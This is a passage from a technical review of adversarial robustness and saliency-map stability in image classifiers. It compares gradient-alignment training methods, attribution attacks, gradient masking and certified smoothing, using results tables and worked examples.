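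An attack on the map can also fail for the same reason that an attack on predictions fails under gradient masking. Ivankay and colleagues found that changing $\beta$, which sets how closely the attack's smooth stand-in follows ReLU, considerably changed an ordinary MNIST network's score. At extreme values, the attack could not find good perturbations, so the map looked stable when it was not. An attack adapted to each defence would at least tune $\beta$, the step size and the number of steps for each network, and keep the worst result. None of these comparisons does this. ART's main paper checks for gradient masking in its predictions, but not in its maps.

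Another weakness is how the attack preserves the predicted class. Ivankay and colleagues' version stops as soon as the class changes instead of steering back to the original class. The search could therefore end early on a network with fragile predictions, such as AAT's.

The random weights at the start of training also affect how well saliency maps hold up. Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of starting weights and attacked their plain gradient maps. Top-k intersection ranged from 9% to 27% for ordinary networks and from 11% to 40% for adversarially trained ones, although clean accuracy was always about 99%. With AAT, the range was only 30% to 39%. A result from a single training run is therefore weak evidence for any of these methods.

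Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that the top-k intersection score penalises harmless local shifts. They propose letting an important pixel match one close by. This change would matter most for maps with fine detail.

Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarial training made maps more stable on small datasets but not on larger ones. Ivankay and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since adversarial training raised top-k intersection from 8% to 81% on Restricted ImageNet. The difference may be due to the data, the attack or the scoring method, and it leaves unclear how well any of these defences would work on full-sized ImageNet.

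A map should change if the network's calculation has changed, and the attacks may alter the class scores considerably even though they preserve the predicted class. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that current tests therefore count weaknesses in the network as failures of the map method. They compare maps only between similar images with similar logits for the predicted class. For each test image, they train a small generative network to produce these variants.

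The test compared pairs of networks, one trained normally and the other for only one or two passes through the data. A standard sensitivity measure ranked saliency map methods differently for the two networks, while the new measure ranked them in the same order for both. However, the new measure averages over generated images and does not search for the worst one, so it cannot replace an attack. It also lets the other classes' logits move any distance, as long as the prediction stays the same.

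A test of a training method such as ART should find weaknesses in the network, but Kiourti and colleagues' objection still affects how to read the results. If ART and adversarial training reduce changes in the logits, their maps may be more stable because the attacker has changed less of the calculation. Reporting the change in the logits next to the change in the map would help show how much of the stability comes from this.

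### Guarantees for smoothed maps

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the problem of weak attacks. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) proposes one for a smoothed map $h$, which averages the saliency maps at random points in a ball of radius $r$ around the image. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the new ball overlaps the old one. Points in the overlap contribute equally to both averages, so only points in just one ball can change the smoothed map.

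Let $V$ be the volume of these unshared points, divided by the volume of one ball, and let $M$ be the greatest length of any single map. The smoothed map can then move by at most $a = MV$. From this, Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine between the original and attacked maps is at least

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + a^2}}$$

This last step is wrong because the worst change need not be perpendicular to $h$. A change that also shortens $h$ can turn it further. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the score $-|x|$ for a one-pixel image. Its gradient is 1 for negative $x$ and −1 for positive $x$. Balls of radius 0.5 around −0.5 and 0.5 just touch, so $V$ is 2 and the smoothed gradients are 1 and −1. Their cosine is −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

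The correct limit is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h\|^2}$ when $a$ is smaller than $\|h\|$, and there is no guarantee otherwise. This condition is hard to meet for images, because balls in many dimensions overlap little. For CIFAR-10, even in the best case, where $\|h\|$ equals $M$, the radius has to be more than about 41 times the budget. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the random points would differ from the image by about 0.37 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough noise to hide most of the picture.

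Smoothing did not help much in practice either. Under an L2 attack, it raised the top-k intersection of Integrated Gradients from 47% to 53% for an ordinary network, but lowered it from 71% to 67% for one trained with RAR. Training with RAR made a much larger difference than smoothing the map afterwards. Wang and Kong's comparison doesn't include ART.

### Smoothing inside the network

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues moved the smoothing into the network. After the first group of layers, they slightly blur each internal feature map, mix the blurred maps with learned weights, and add the result to the original features. They train the network with ordinary adversarial training. The blur is meant to remove abrupt internal changes that would otherwise make the input gradient jump.

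They measured how sparse the maps were with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a few pixels dominate. For stability, they used relative output stability, or ROS:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{A(x) - A(x')}{A(x)}\right\|}{\|z(x) - z(x')\|}$$

The numerator is the change in each pixel's score divided by its original score, and the denominator is the change in the logits, kept above a small minimum to avoid dividing by zero. The maximum is taken over nearby images with the same predicted class. A lower ROS means a more stable map. The table shows the results for plain gradients.

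| Training | Fashion-MNIST, Gini | Fashion-MNIST, ROS | CIFAR-10, Gini | CIFAR-10, ROS | Imagenette, Gini | Imagenette, ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable, raising ROS on every dataset. Smoothing recovered only part of the lost stability, although Bhusal and colleagues write that it restores stability. It reversed about two thirds of the rise in ROS on Fashion-MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian blur with a median filter gave the lowest ROS on Fashion-MNIST for plain gradients but the highest for Integrated Gradients.

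The rise in ROS may not mean that adversarial training makes maps less stable, because ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. If a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If the same perturbation changes a robust network's map by 4% and its logits by 0.1, the ratio is 0.4. The robust network's map is more stable, but its ROS is twice as high because the change in its logits is smaller by a larger factor than the change in its map. Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage because many of their scores are close to zero. An increase of 0.1 is a relative change of 0.2 for a pixel that starts at 0.5, but 100 for one that starts at 0.001.

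The researchers instead used a measure of structural similarity to compare maps before and after Gaussian noise. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing increased their stability further. They did not run an attribution attack.

They also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, covering 20 images and three networks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14.

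Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training, and smoothing hardly affected trust. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary one's. Some said the smoothed maps matched the object better. The ratings concern single maps of unperturbed images, so they measure how convincing a map looks, not whether it would survive an attack.

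## Whether aligned gradients protect the predicted class

Networks trained to have aligned gradients classify far more attacked images correctly than ordinary networks do, but usually fewer than adversarially trained networks, especially under L-infinity attacks. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the gradient's direction, because this training can also shorten the gradient, and a short gradient protects predictions regardless of its direction.

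### What an attacker can still gain

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$. Lin and colleagues base their case for aligning the loss gradient with the image on this approximation. If the two are parallel, a small perturbation at right angles to the image leaves the loss almost unchanged. But nothing forces an attacker to move at right angles to the image. An attacker with an L2 budget does best to move straight along the gradient, which raises the loss by about

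$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \delta \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2$$

Whether aligned gradients protect the predicted class depends on the gradient's length, not its direction. An L2 budget allows a perturbation of the same size in every direction, so turning the gradient toward the image without shortening it doesn't reduce the attacker's gain.

Suppose two classifiers receive the image (0.8, 0.4). The correct class leads its rival by $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ in the first and by $20x_1 + 10x_2 - 19$ in the second. Both leads equal 1, and both gradients are exactly parallel to the image. But the gradients have lengths of 2.24 and 22.4, so the distances to the decision boundary are 0.45 and 0.045. An attacker has to dim the image by half to fool the first classifier, but by only 5% to fool the second.

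Aligning the gradient with the image can even help an L-infinity attacker, who gains $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's L1 norm. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the gradient is spread over many pixels. If a CIFAR-10-sized image has half of its 3,072 colour values at 0.25 and half at 0.75, a gradient parallel to it has an L1 norm about 50 times its L2 norm, close to the maximum ratio of 55. A gradient confined to a tenth of the values has a ratio of at most 18, so at the same L2 norm, the image-like gradient gives the attacker almost three times as much.

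### Attacks that only change the contrast

Lin and colleagues answer that moving parallel to the image mostly scales its existing pixel values, which changes only the brightness or contrast. The usual budgets also keep such changes small. The image in the last example has a length of 31, so an L2 budget of 0.5 can brighten or dim it by at most 1.6%.

In a ReLU network without biases, this answer is exactly right. Dimming the image multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the predicted class cannot change until the image is completely black. With biases, the class can change sooner, as it does in the classifier that a 5% dimming fools. If a network with biases barely responds to changes in brightness and its gradient is parallel to the image, the gradient must be short, so the answer does depend on the gradient's length.

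In 2020, Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered in 15 ordinary ways, each at five levels of severity. Altered contrast reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.3% to 87.6%. Accuracy fell further for ART, the network trained with an alignment loss (from 89.8% to 56.7%), and for the adversarially trained network (from 87.3% to 57.9%). Gaussian noise reversed the order, and the ordinary network scored 49.2% while ART scored 85.4%. This is what one would expect if training had shifted the network's sensitivity away from noise and toward the image. However, adversarial training had much the same effect, so the alignment loss may not be the cause.

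Ganz and colleagues (2023) ran an attack that searches for the smallest reduction in contrast that changes the prediction. Their network trained on diffusion-based class directions kept 44.7% accuracy, compared with 20.0% for one adversarially trained against L2 attacks. They don't list the budget for these results, but it was probably well above 0.5, because both networks were more accurate under AutoAttack at 0.5. Pointing the gradient toward classes may therefore leave a network less exposed to changes in contrast than adversarial training does. Large changes in contrast often fooled robust networks in both sets of tests, so one can't assume that moving along the image is harmless.

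### Class directions under AutoAttack

Ganz and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that alignment protects predictions, because they never trained on perturbed images and tested with AutoAttack. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The L2 budget is 0.5 and the L-infinity budget is 8/255.

| Training | ResNet, clean | ResNet, L2 | ResNet, L-infinity | ViT, clean | ViT, L2 | ViT, L-infinity |
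|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Toward one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Toward the class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Toward the nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
| Diffusion-based direction | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
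| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

On the ResNet, the diffusion-based direction came within six points of adversarial training against the L2 attack. Against the L-infinity attack, it trailed the network trained against it by almost 14 points but outperformed the one trained against L2 attacks. Ganz and colleagues suggest that their method does better against L2 attacks because cosine similarity is based on the L2 norm.

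Training each class's gradient to point toward a single arbitrary photograph of that class raised accuracy under the L2 attack from zero to 46.63%. One photograph of a cat is a poor guide to what makes an image more like a cat, so what the target shows is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The target's smoothness might protect the predicted class. If each logit gradient matched its target exactly, the network would make the same predictions as a linear classifier, so the correct class's lead over a rival class would have no curvature. The cosine penalty is less strict because it leaves the gradients' lengths free, but it still favours gradients that change gradually from one image to the next. Replacing each class's photograph with a picture of random noise would be a good control, because it would keep the smoothness and remove the meaning, but Ganz and colleagues' comparisons don't include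 it.

The simple targets were much less effective on the vision transformer, giving at most about 15% accuracy under the L2 attack and almost none under the L-infinity attack. The diffusion-based direction still worked well and beat both kinds of adversarial training against the L2 attack. Adversarial training is a weak baseline here because it works poorly on vision transformers trained from random weights.

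The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 on two other datasets, STL and CIFAR-100. STL has ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images, and its images are larger than CIFAR-10's. The L-infinity budget is 4/255 on STL and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and the L2 budget is 0.5 on both.

| Training | STL, clean | STL, L2 | STL, L-infinity | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, L2 | CIFAR-100, L-infinity |
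|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toward the class mean | 70.66 | 58.90 | 33.71 | 58.89 | 19.94 | 2.78 |
| Diffusion-based direction | 74.79 | 65.96 | 43.53 | 55.94 | 29.25 | 8.24 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 54.90 | 46.33 | 28.30 | 52.92 | 26.31 | 14.63 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 54.99 | 46.04 | 23.33 | 58.05 | 30.51 | 8.03 |

On STL, the network trained with the diffusion-based direction was 20 points more accurate under the L2 attack than the one trained with L2 adversarial training. Most of this gap was already present on clean images, where adversarial training had lowered accuracy by 28 points. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the diffusion-based network still classified 88% correctly under attack, and the adversarially trained one 84%. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, so the result is better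 evidence of how well alignment works on a small dataset than of how well it resists attack. The L2 attack is also weaker on STL than on CIFAR-10, because STL images have nine times as many colour values and about three times the L2 norm, which makes a budget of 0.5 about a third as large relative to the image.

Alignment did best against attacks not seen in training, to which adversarial training often transfers badly. With the L2 budget doubled to 1, the diffusion-based ResNet kept 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.8% for the network trained against L2 attacks of 0.5. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that training against the larger budget would have helped the adversarially trained network but greatly reduced its clean accuracy. With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the diffusion-based network kept only 1.9%, while the network adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of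 8/255 kept 8.0%.

The researchers also added their penalty to adversarial training. On a ResNet-18 trained against L2 attacks, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and from 19.6% to 23.5% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They then tested it on a larger network trained against L-infinity attacks with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8% against L-infinity attacks and from 57.4% to 62.7% against L2 attacks. For both networks, the gain was larger against the kind of attack not used in training.

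### Penalising the gradient's length

If an attacker's gain depends on the gradient's length, the obvious remedy is to shorten the gradient. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on clean ImageNet images with the loss

$$0.8\,\mathcal{L} + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1$$

Here the budget $\varepsilon$ is 4/255, and dividing it by $\sigma = 0.225$ converts it to the network's normalised pixel scale. The added term is 1.2 times the first-order estimate of how much an L-infinity attacker can raise the loss. The method therefore resembles adversarial training, but it uses a formula instead of searching for a perturbation.

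The table compares it with their edge regularisation, which constrains the gradient's direction. AutoAttack used an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The last column gives the correlation between the logarithm of the saliency map and the logarithm of the image's edges.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 |
| Edge regularisation | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.61 |
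| Penalty on gradient length | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.56 |

Edge regularisation gave the most edge-like saliency maps but the least robust of the three defended networks. Its robust accuracy of 35.02% is a large improvement on zero, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take it as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the penalty on gradient length gained almost 17 points more, and it produced edge-like maps without targeting edges. Among these networks, how closely a map follows the edges is a poor guide to robustness.

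The penalty on length came even closer to adversarial training at smaller budgets, with 72.0% against 72.5% at 1/255. The gap grew with the budget. This may be because the length of the loss gradient and the curvature of the loss both grew faster along the direction of an attack in the network trained with the penalty. On clean images, the two networks had the same average L2 gradient length, 0.31, and about the same curvature. A penalty that acts only at the training images, whether on length or on direction, controls the loss less well around them.

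Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested their gradient-length penalty on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison with Ganz and colleagues' diffusion-based class direction. Both groups used versions of ResNet-18 and ran AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 77.7% with the length penalty and 78.6% with the class direction, but accuracy under attack was 39.6% with the penalty and 24.0% with the class direction. Controlling the length therefore looks like the better choice against L-infinity attacks, although the networks had different training schedules. A penalty on the L1 norm is designed for this kind of attack, so the gap might be smaller or reversed against an L2 attack.

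### ART

ART's predictions were less robust than those from adversarial training when Singh and colleagues tested both with a 40-step PGD attack and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This is unsurprising because ART searches for perturbations that damage the alignment, not the prediction.

| Dataset | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked | ART, clean | ART, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 44.07% | 89.84% | 37.58% |
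| SVHN | 92.84% | 50.12% | 95.47% | 43.56% |
| GTSRB | 98.36% | 87.49% | 98.47% | 84.66% |
| Flower | 92.64% | 69.85% | 93.21% | 33.08% |

ART was more accurate than adversarial training on clean images and less accurate under attack on all four datasets. However, it was more accurate against an L2 attack with a budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, at 39.7% compared with 29.7%. The adversarial training had used L-infinity attacks, so this matches the pattern in Ganz and colleagues' results.

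On Flower, ART's accuracy under attack was less than half that of adversarial training, although the two methods had kept almost the same share of top pixels under an attribution attack. This is possible even though maps and predictions are linked. If a map's scores add up to the logit, as they do for Integrated Gradients with a baseline whose logit is zero, then

$$|z_y(x) - z_y(x')| \le \|A(x) - A(x')\|_1$$

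A map whose values barely change therefore guarantees a stable logit. But the usual stability measures compare rankings, not values. In the two-pixel example, the scores for class A are 2.4 and 0.4, and its logit is 2.8. If an attack halved both scores, the logit would fall to 1.4, but top-k intersection and Kendall's tau would remain perfect. Another class's logit can also rise without affecting class A's map.

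In an appendix, Singh and colleagues test some of their method's components separately, measuring accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Training the network only to keep its gradient the same on the perturbed image gave 15.2%. Reducing the L2 distance between gradient and image gave 16.6%, and raising their cosine similarity gave 36.0%. Adding a rival class, as the full method does, gave 37.5%. All four versions used perturbed images in training, so the results look like good evidence that alignment helps protect the predicted class.

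Some of the 19-point difference between the two versions may come from the gradient's length. For a given angle between the gradient and the image, the L2 distance is smallest when the gradient's length equals the image's length times the cosine of that angle. A normalised CIFAR-10 image is about 55 units long, so reducing the distance can encourage a very long gradient, which makes a network easy to fool. Cosine similarity doesn't have this effect because it doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

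Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed CURE in 2018. It penalises the curvature of the loss and has no alignment target, yet it was more robust than ART. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, CURE kept 41.4% accuracy, ART 37.7% and JARN 15.5%. CURE was less accurate than ART on clean images, at 83.1% against 89.8%.

When Singh and colleagues changed ART's search to look for perturbations that also raise the classification loss, accuracy under the 40-step attack rose to 52.3%, eight points above adversarial training. But the saliency maps became less stable, as the share of top pixels that survived an attribution attack fell from 93% to 74%. Singh and colleagues measured the eight-point gain only with PGD, and it is much larger than the one- to two-point gains that Ganz and colleagues measured with AutoAttack against the kind of attack used in training.

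### DeepDefense and gradient masking

Gradient masking can occur when the gradient vanishes, as in the network with very large logits described earlier. It can also occur when the gradient changes too abruptly for an attack to follow, or when it is smooth but points in a harmless direction. This last case is a particular risk for a method that trains the gradient to point along the image.

Several tests can expose gradient masking. Without masking, extra steps should make little difference once an attack has converged, and changing the attack's loss should not make accuracy collapse. Attacks that don't use the network's gradient, or that use perturbations computed on another network, should also do no better than a direct attack.

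The penalty on gradient length passed such tests. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components reduced accuracy by only 0.02 points, and perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct ones. ART also passed some. Its accuracy fell only from 37.4% to 37.2% when PGD went from 100 to 500 steps, and it was 44.7% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. However, neither SPSA nor a longer PGD attack replaces AutoAttack's targeted attack, which tries to change the prediction to particular wrong classes.

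That is the relevant attack for DeepDefense, the 2025 paper in which Lin and colleagues introduced Gradient-Feature Alignment. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five training runs. They attacked only images that all of their networks classified correctly beforehand, so the figures are shares of those images. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, APGD is the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square is the search that uses no gradients.

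| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial | Alignment at one layer | Alignment at three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| APGD, targeted | 0.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Square | 8.1% | 27.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.4% | 86.5% |

The last row cannot be right if all the attacks had the same budget. AutoAttack includes both kinds of APGD and Square, so accuracy under it can't be higher than under the most successful of these. It should be zero for the ordinary network and at most 19.4% for the three-layer version. Lin and colleagues write that they gave each attack the same settings for every network, but they leave the settings out of the table. Either AutoAttack had a much smaller budget than the others, or it did not run properly.

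The budgets may differ between other rows as well. The adversarially trained network did much better under APGD than under PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. Comparing networks within a row is therefore safer than comparing attacks within a column.

In this comparison, the alignment networks did far better than the adversarially trained network under FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square, but worse under targeted APGD. Switching from APGD to its targeted version reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by a third and the three-layer network's by two thirds. The targeted result varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of seven points, but such a steep fall is still a strong sign of gradient masking.

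The alignment loss leaves room for this, because it constrains only one combination of the logit gradients. Lin and colleagues train with squared error, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = 2\sum_k (z_k - t_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

If the correct class has an output of 1.1 and a wrong class has 0.01, their gradients have weights of 0.2 and 0.02. The wrong class's gradient hardly affects the sum, so it can point in almost any direction without disrupting the alignment. An attack that tries to raise that class's output can follow its gradient directly.

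Lin and colleagues also report that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, needed changes 20 to 30 times larger to fool their networks. They explain that the alignment makes DeepFool search along the image, the direction in which most networks are already most robust. DeepFool therefore did not find the smallest perturbation, and the targeted attack fooled these networks more easily.

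The Square result is some evidence for the method, because that attack can't be misled by gradients. But random search is usually weaker than a well-designed gradient attack, so the Square result doesn't outweigh the method's failure under the targeted attack. Judged by the lowest figure among the attacks with believable results, DeepDefense did much better than ordinary training but no better than adversarial training.

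### Direction, length and borrowed knowledge

Ganz and colleagues point out that their penalty acts on the gradient's direction regardless of its length. This is true of the formula, but training may still shorten the gradients. For image alignment in a ReLU network without biases, raising the cosine at a fixed logit value necessarily shortens the gradient.

Class directions have no such exact link with length, so one has to measure the gradients. Ganz and colleagues found that a heavier penalty made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust, but that would also happen if the heavier penalty shortened the gradients. This is a serious possibility, because Noack and colleagues got most of the protection against an L2 attack from meaningless targets, which were shuffled saliency maps. Direction does seem to add something, though, since their robust targets did better than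 a penalty that made the gradients even shorter.

Information from another model may also contribute. Ganz and colleagues avoided robust teachers for this reason, but their best targets came from a diffusion model that had learned what each class looks like. On the vision transformer, these targets raised clean accuracy by five points, while targets made from training images lowered it slightly. Ganz and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, which a large network needs on a small dataset. But if any alignment penalty were enough, the targets made from training images should have helped too. It seems more likely that the transformer gained information about the classes from the diffusion model, which may also explain some of its 61% accuracy under the L2 attack.

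Isolating the effect of gradient direction would require training networks with meaningful and meaningless targets that are equally easy to learn, matching their clean accuracy and gradient lengths, and attacking them all with AutoAttack. None of these studies did this. The simple targets give the best current estimate of what alignment achieves without a learned teacher, which ranges from 47% on a ResNet to 15% on a vision transformer under the same L2 attack.

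### Aligned gradients and training images

Meaningful gradients may also help attackers recover training images. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a classifier's gradient to steer an image generator until it produces a recognisable face of someone in the training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* measured alignment as the share of each classifier's loss gradient that lay along changes the generator could make. This share was 0.39 to 0.51 for adversarially trained classifiers and 0.14 to 0.22 for undefended ones. Classifiers with higher alignment tended to leak more, but the relationship was weak, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.085 on 32 held-out classifiers (1 would be a perfect fit). Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack together predicted leakage better, with a pseudo-R² of 0.598 for the same inversion attack and 0.740 with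 stronger attacks and a different network judging the faces. None of these classifiers was trained with an alignment regulariser, so it is still unknown whether such training makes leaks worse.

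## Whether an image-like map shows what the model uses

A saliency map can look like the image and stay stable under attack, yet highlight pixels that have no effect on the classifier's predictions. This can happen because predictions depend only on the differences between logits, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of a single logit. Maps from robust classifiers have done fairly well in tests of faithfulness, which is how well a map shows what a prediction depends on. But most of those classifiers became robust through adversarial training rather than a reward for image-like gradients.

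### A term that every logit shares

The two template classifiers compared earlier made the same predictions because their logits differed only by a shared term, $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that any function of the image, $g$, can serve as such a term:

$$\tilde z_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla_x \tilde z_k(x) = \nabla_x z_k(x) + \nabla_x g(x)$$

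The new classifier gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible image, but each of its logit gradients differs by $\nabla_x g$.

Suppose a two-pixel classifier has logits $z_A = x_1 - x_2 + 1$ and $z_B = x_2 - x_1$, with gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At the image (1, 1), the logits are 1 and 0, so A has a probability of 73%, and both gradients have a cosine similarity of 0 with the image. Adding $5\|x\|^2$ to both logits raises them to 11 and 10 and leaves A's probability at 73%. But the added term has gradient $10x$, which is (10, 10) here, so the gradient of A's logit becomes (11, 9), and its cosine similarity with the image rises to 0.995.

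Adding the same function to every logit can also make the map highlight a pixel that has no effect on the predictions. If the two logits are $x_1$ and $-x_1$, the predictions depend only on the first pixel. Adding $5\|x\|^2$ to both logits leaves the predictions unchanged, but at the image (0.2, 0.8) it changes the gradient of the first logit from (1, 0) to (3, 8), which makes the second pixel the brightest in the map.

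Such a map is also hard to attack, because the shared part changes only as much as the image does. An earlier example used the score $0.8x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 50(x_2 - 0.4)^2$, whose gradient turned by 99 degrees when the second pixel of (0.8, 0.4) became 0.03 darker. Suppose this score is A's logit and B's logit is always 0. If we add $50\|x\|^2$ to both logits, the same perturbation turns the gradient of A's logit by only 3.5 degrees. The gradient of A's lead over B still turns by 99 degrees, so the classifier is as erratic as before, but an attribution attack on the logit map would not reveal this.

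Integrated Gradients has the same problem. With a black baseline, the added term $5\|x\|^2$ gives each pixel an extra score of $5x_i^2$, so this map also comes to resemble the image's brightness.

The trick also works on full-sized networks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a change to VGG19, an ImageNet network, that makes every logit depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer but leaves the softmax outputs the same. The change radically altered the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's late feature maps by the gradient of a logit.

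A simple way to fix a map is to subtract the average of all the logit gradients, which removes anything they share. In the first example the average is (10, 10), and subtracting it from (11, 9) gives back (1, −1). A shared term also doesn't affect the gradient of a class's log-probability.

### What a logit gradient describes

Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation of why ordinary logit gradients have any structure. One can read $e^{z_k(x)}$, up to a constant, as the probability of seeing image $x$ together with class $k$. The logit gradient is then the direction in which the image becomes more probable as a member of that class. Adding the same function of $x$ to every logit changes how probable each image is overall, but not the probabilities the model assigns to the classes given that image. An image-like logit gradient may therefore reflect what the network has learned about images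 in general rather than how it tells classes apart.

To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One used score matching, an extra loss term that fits the logit gradients to the true direction of increasing probability. Another had a term that worsened this fit, and a third had a penalty on gradient size. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and counted how many an independent classifier recognised.

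| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Worsened fit | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The researchers also replaced the least important pixels, according to each network's map, with the image's average colour. Accuracy held up best in the networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty. Those networks might tolerate missing pixels better, so the researchers repeated the test on only the ordinary network, using the maps from all four. The maps from the score-matched and penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own map did.

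Srinivas and Fleuret take this as evidence that the maps are more explanatory. But a map from a different network can't contain anything specific to the ordinary network. It may do well because it shows which pixels are unimportant to most classifiers, such as plain background. Because such a map can do well, the test is a weak measure of what one particular model uses. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers where possible.

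### Which regularisers reward a shared term

Adding the same large term to every logit can satisfy some alignment penalties without changing any prediction, if the gradient of that shared term resembles the target. The table shows how this would affect each training term.

| Training term | Gradient it acts on | Effect of the shared term |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the image | One logit | Lowers the penalty |
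| Edge regularisation | One likely class's logit | Lowers the penalty |
| ART | Correct and rival logits | No reward |
| Directions toward class averages | All logits | Can lower the penalty |
| Directions from a diffusion model | All logits | Can't match every class |
| JARN, IGAM and the penalty on loss-gradient length | Cross-entropy loss | None |
| GFA | Squared-error loss | Can lower the penalty |

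ART's negative example protects it against a large term added to both classes' logits. Such a term pushes both cosines toward 1, which leaves almost no gap between them, and the loss rewards only that gap. In the first example, both cosines rise from 0 to 0.995, so the loss stays at 0.69. For the two-pixel classifier with logits $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$, adding $5\|x\|^2$ to both logits raises the loss at (0.8, 0.4) from 0.60 to 0.69.

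ART's negative example removes the reward for a shared term so large that the map becomes nearly a copy of the image, but a moderate shared term can still lower the loss. Subtracting $1.25\|x\|^2$ from both logits of that classifier changes their gradients from (3, 1) and (1, 2) to (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The cosines become 0.89 and −0.32, and the loss falls to 0.26. The predictions don't change, but A's map becomes less like the image.

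Class averages are a weak target for a similar reason. The average of many photographs is a blur, and the blurs for different classes look alike. The directions from a typical photograph to these averages are therefore close together, so one shared direction can roughly match them all. This is harder with targets from a diffusion model, because they subtract the part all classes share.

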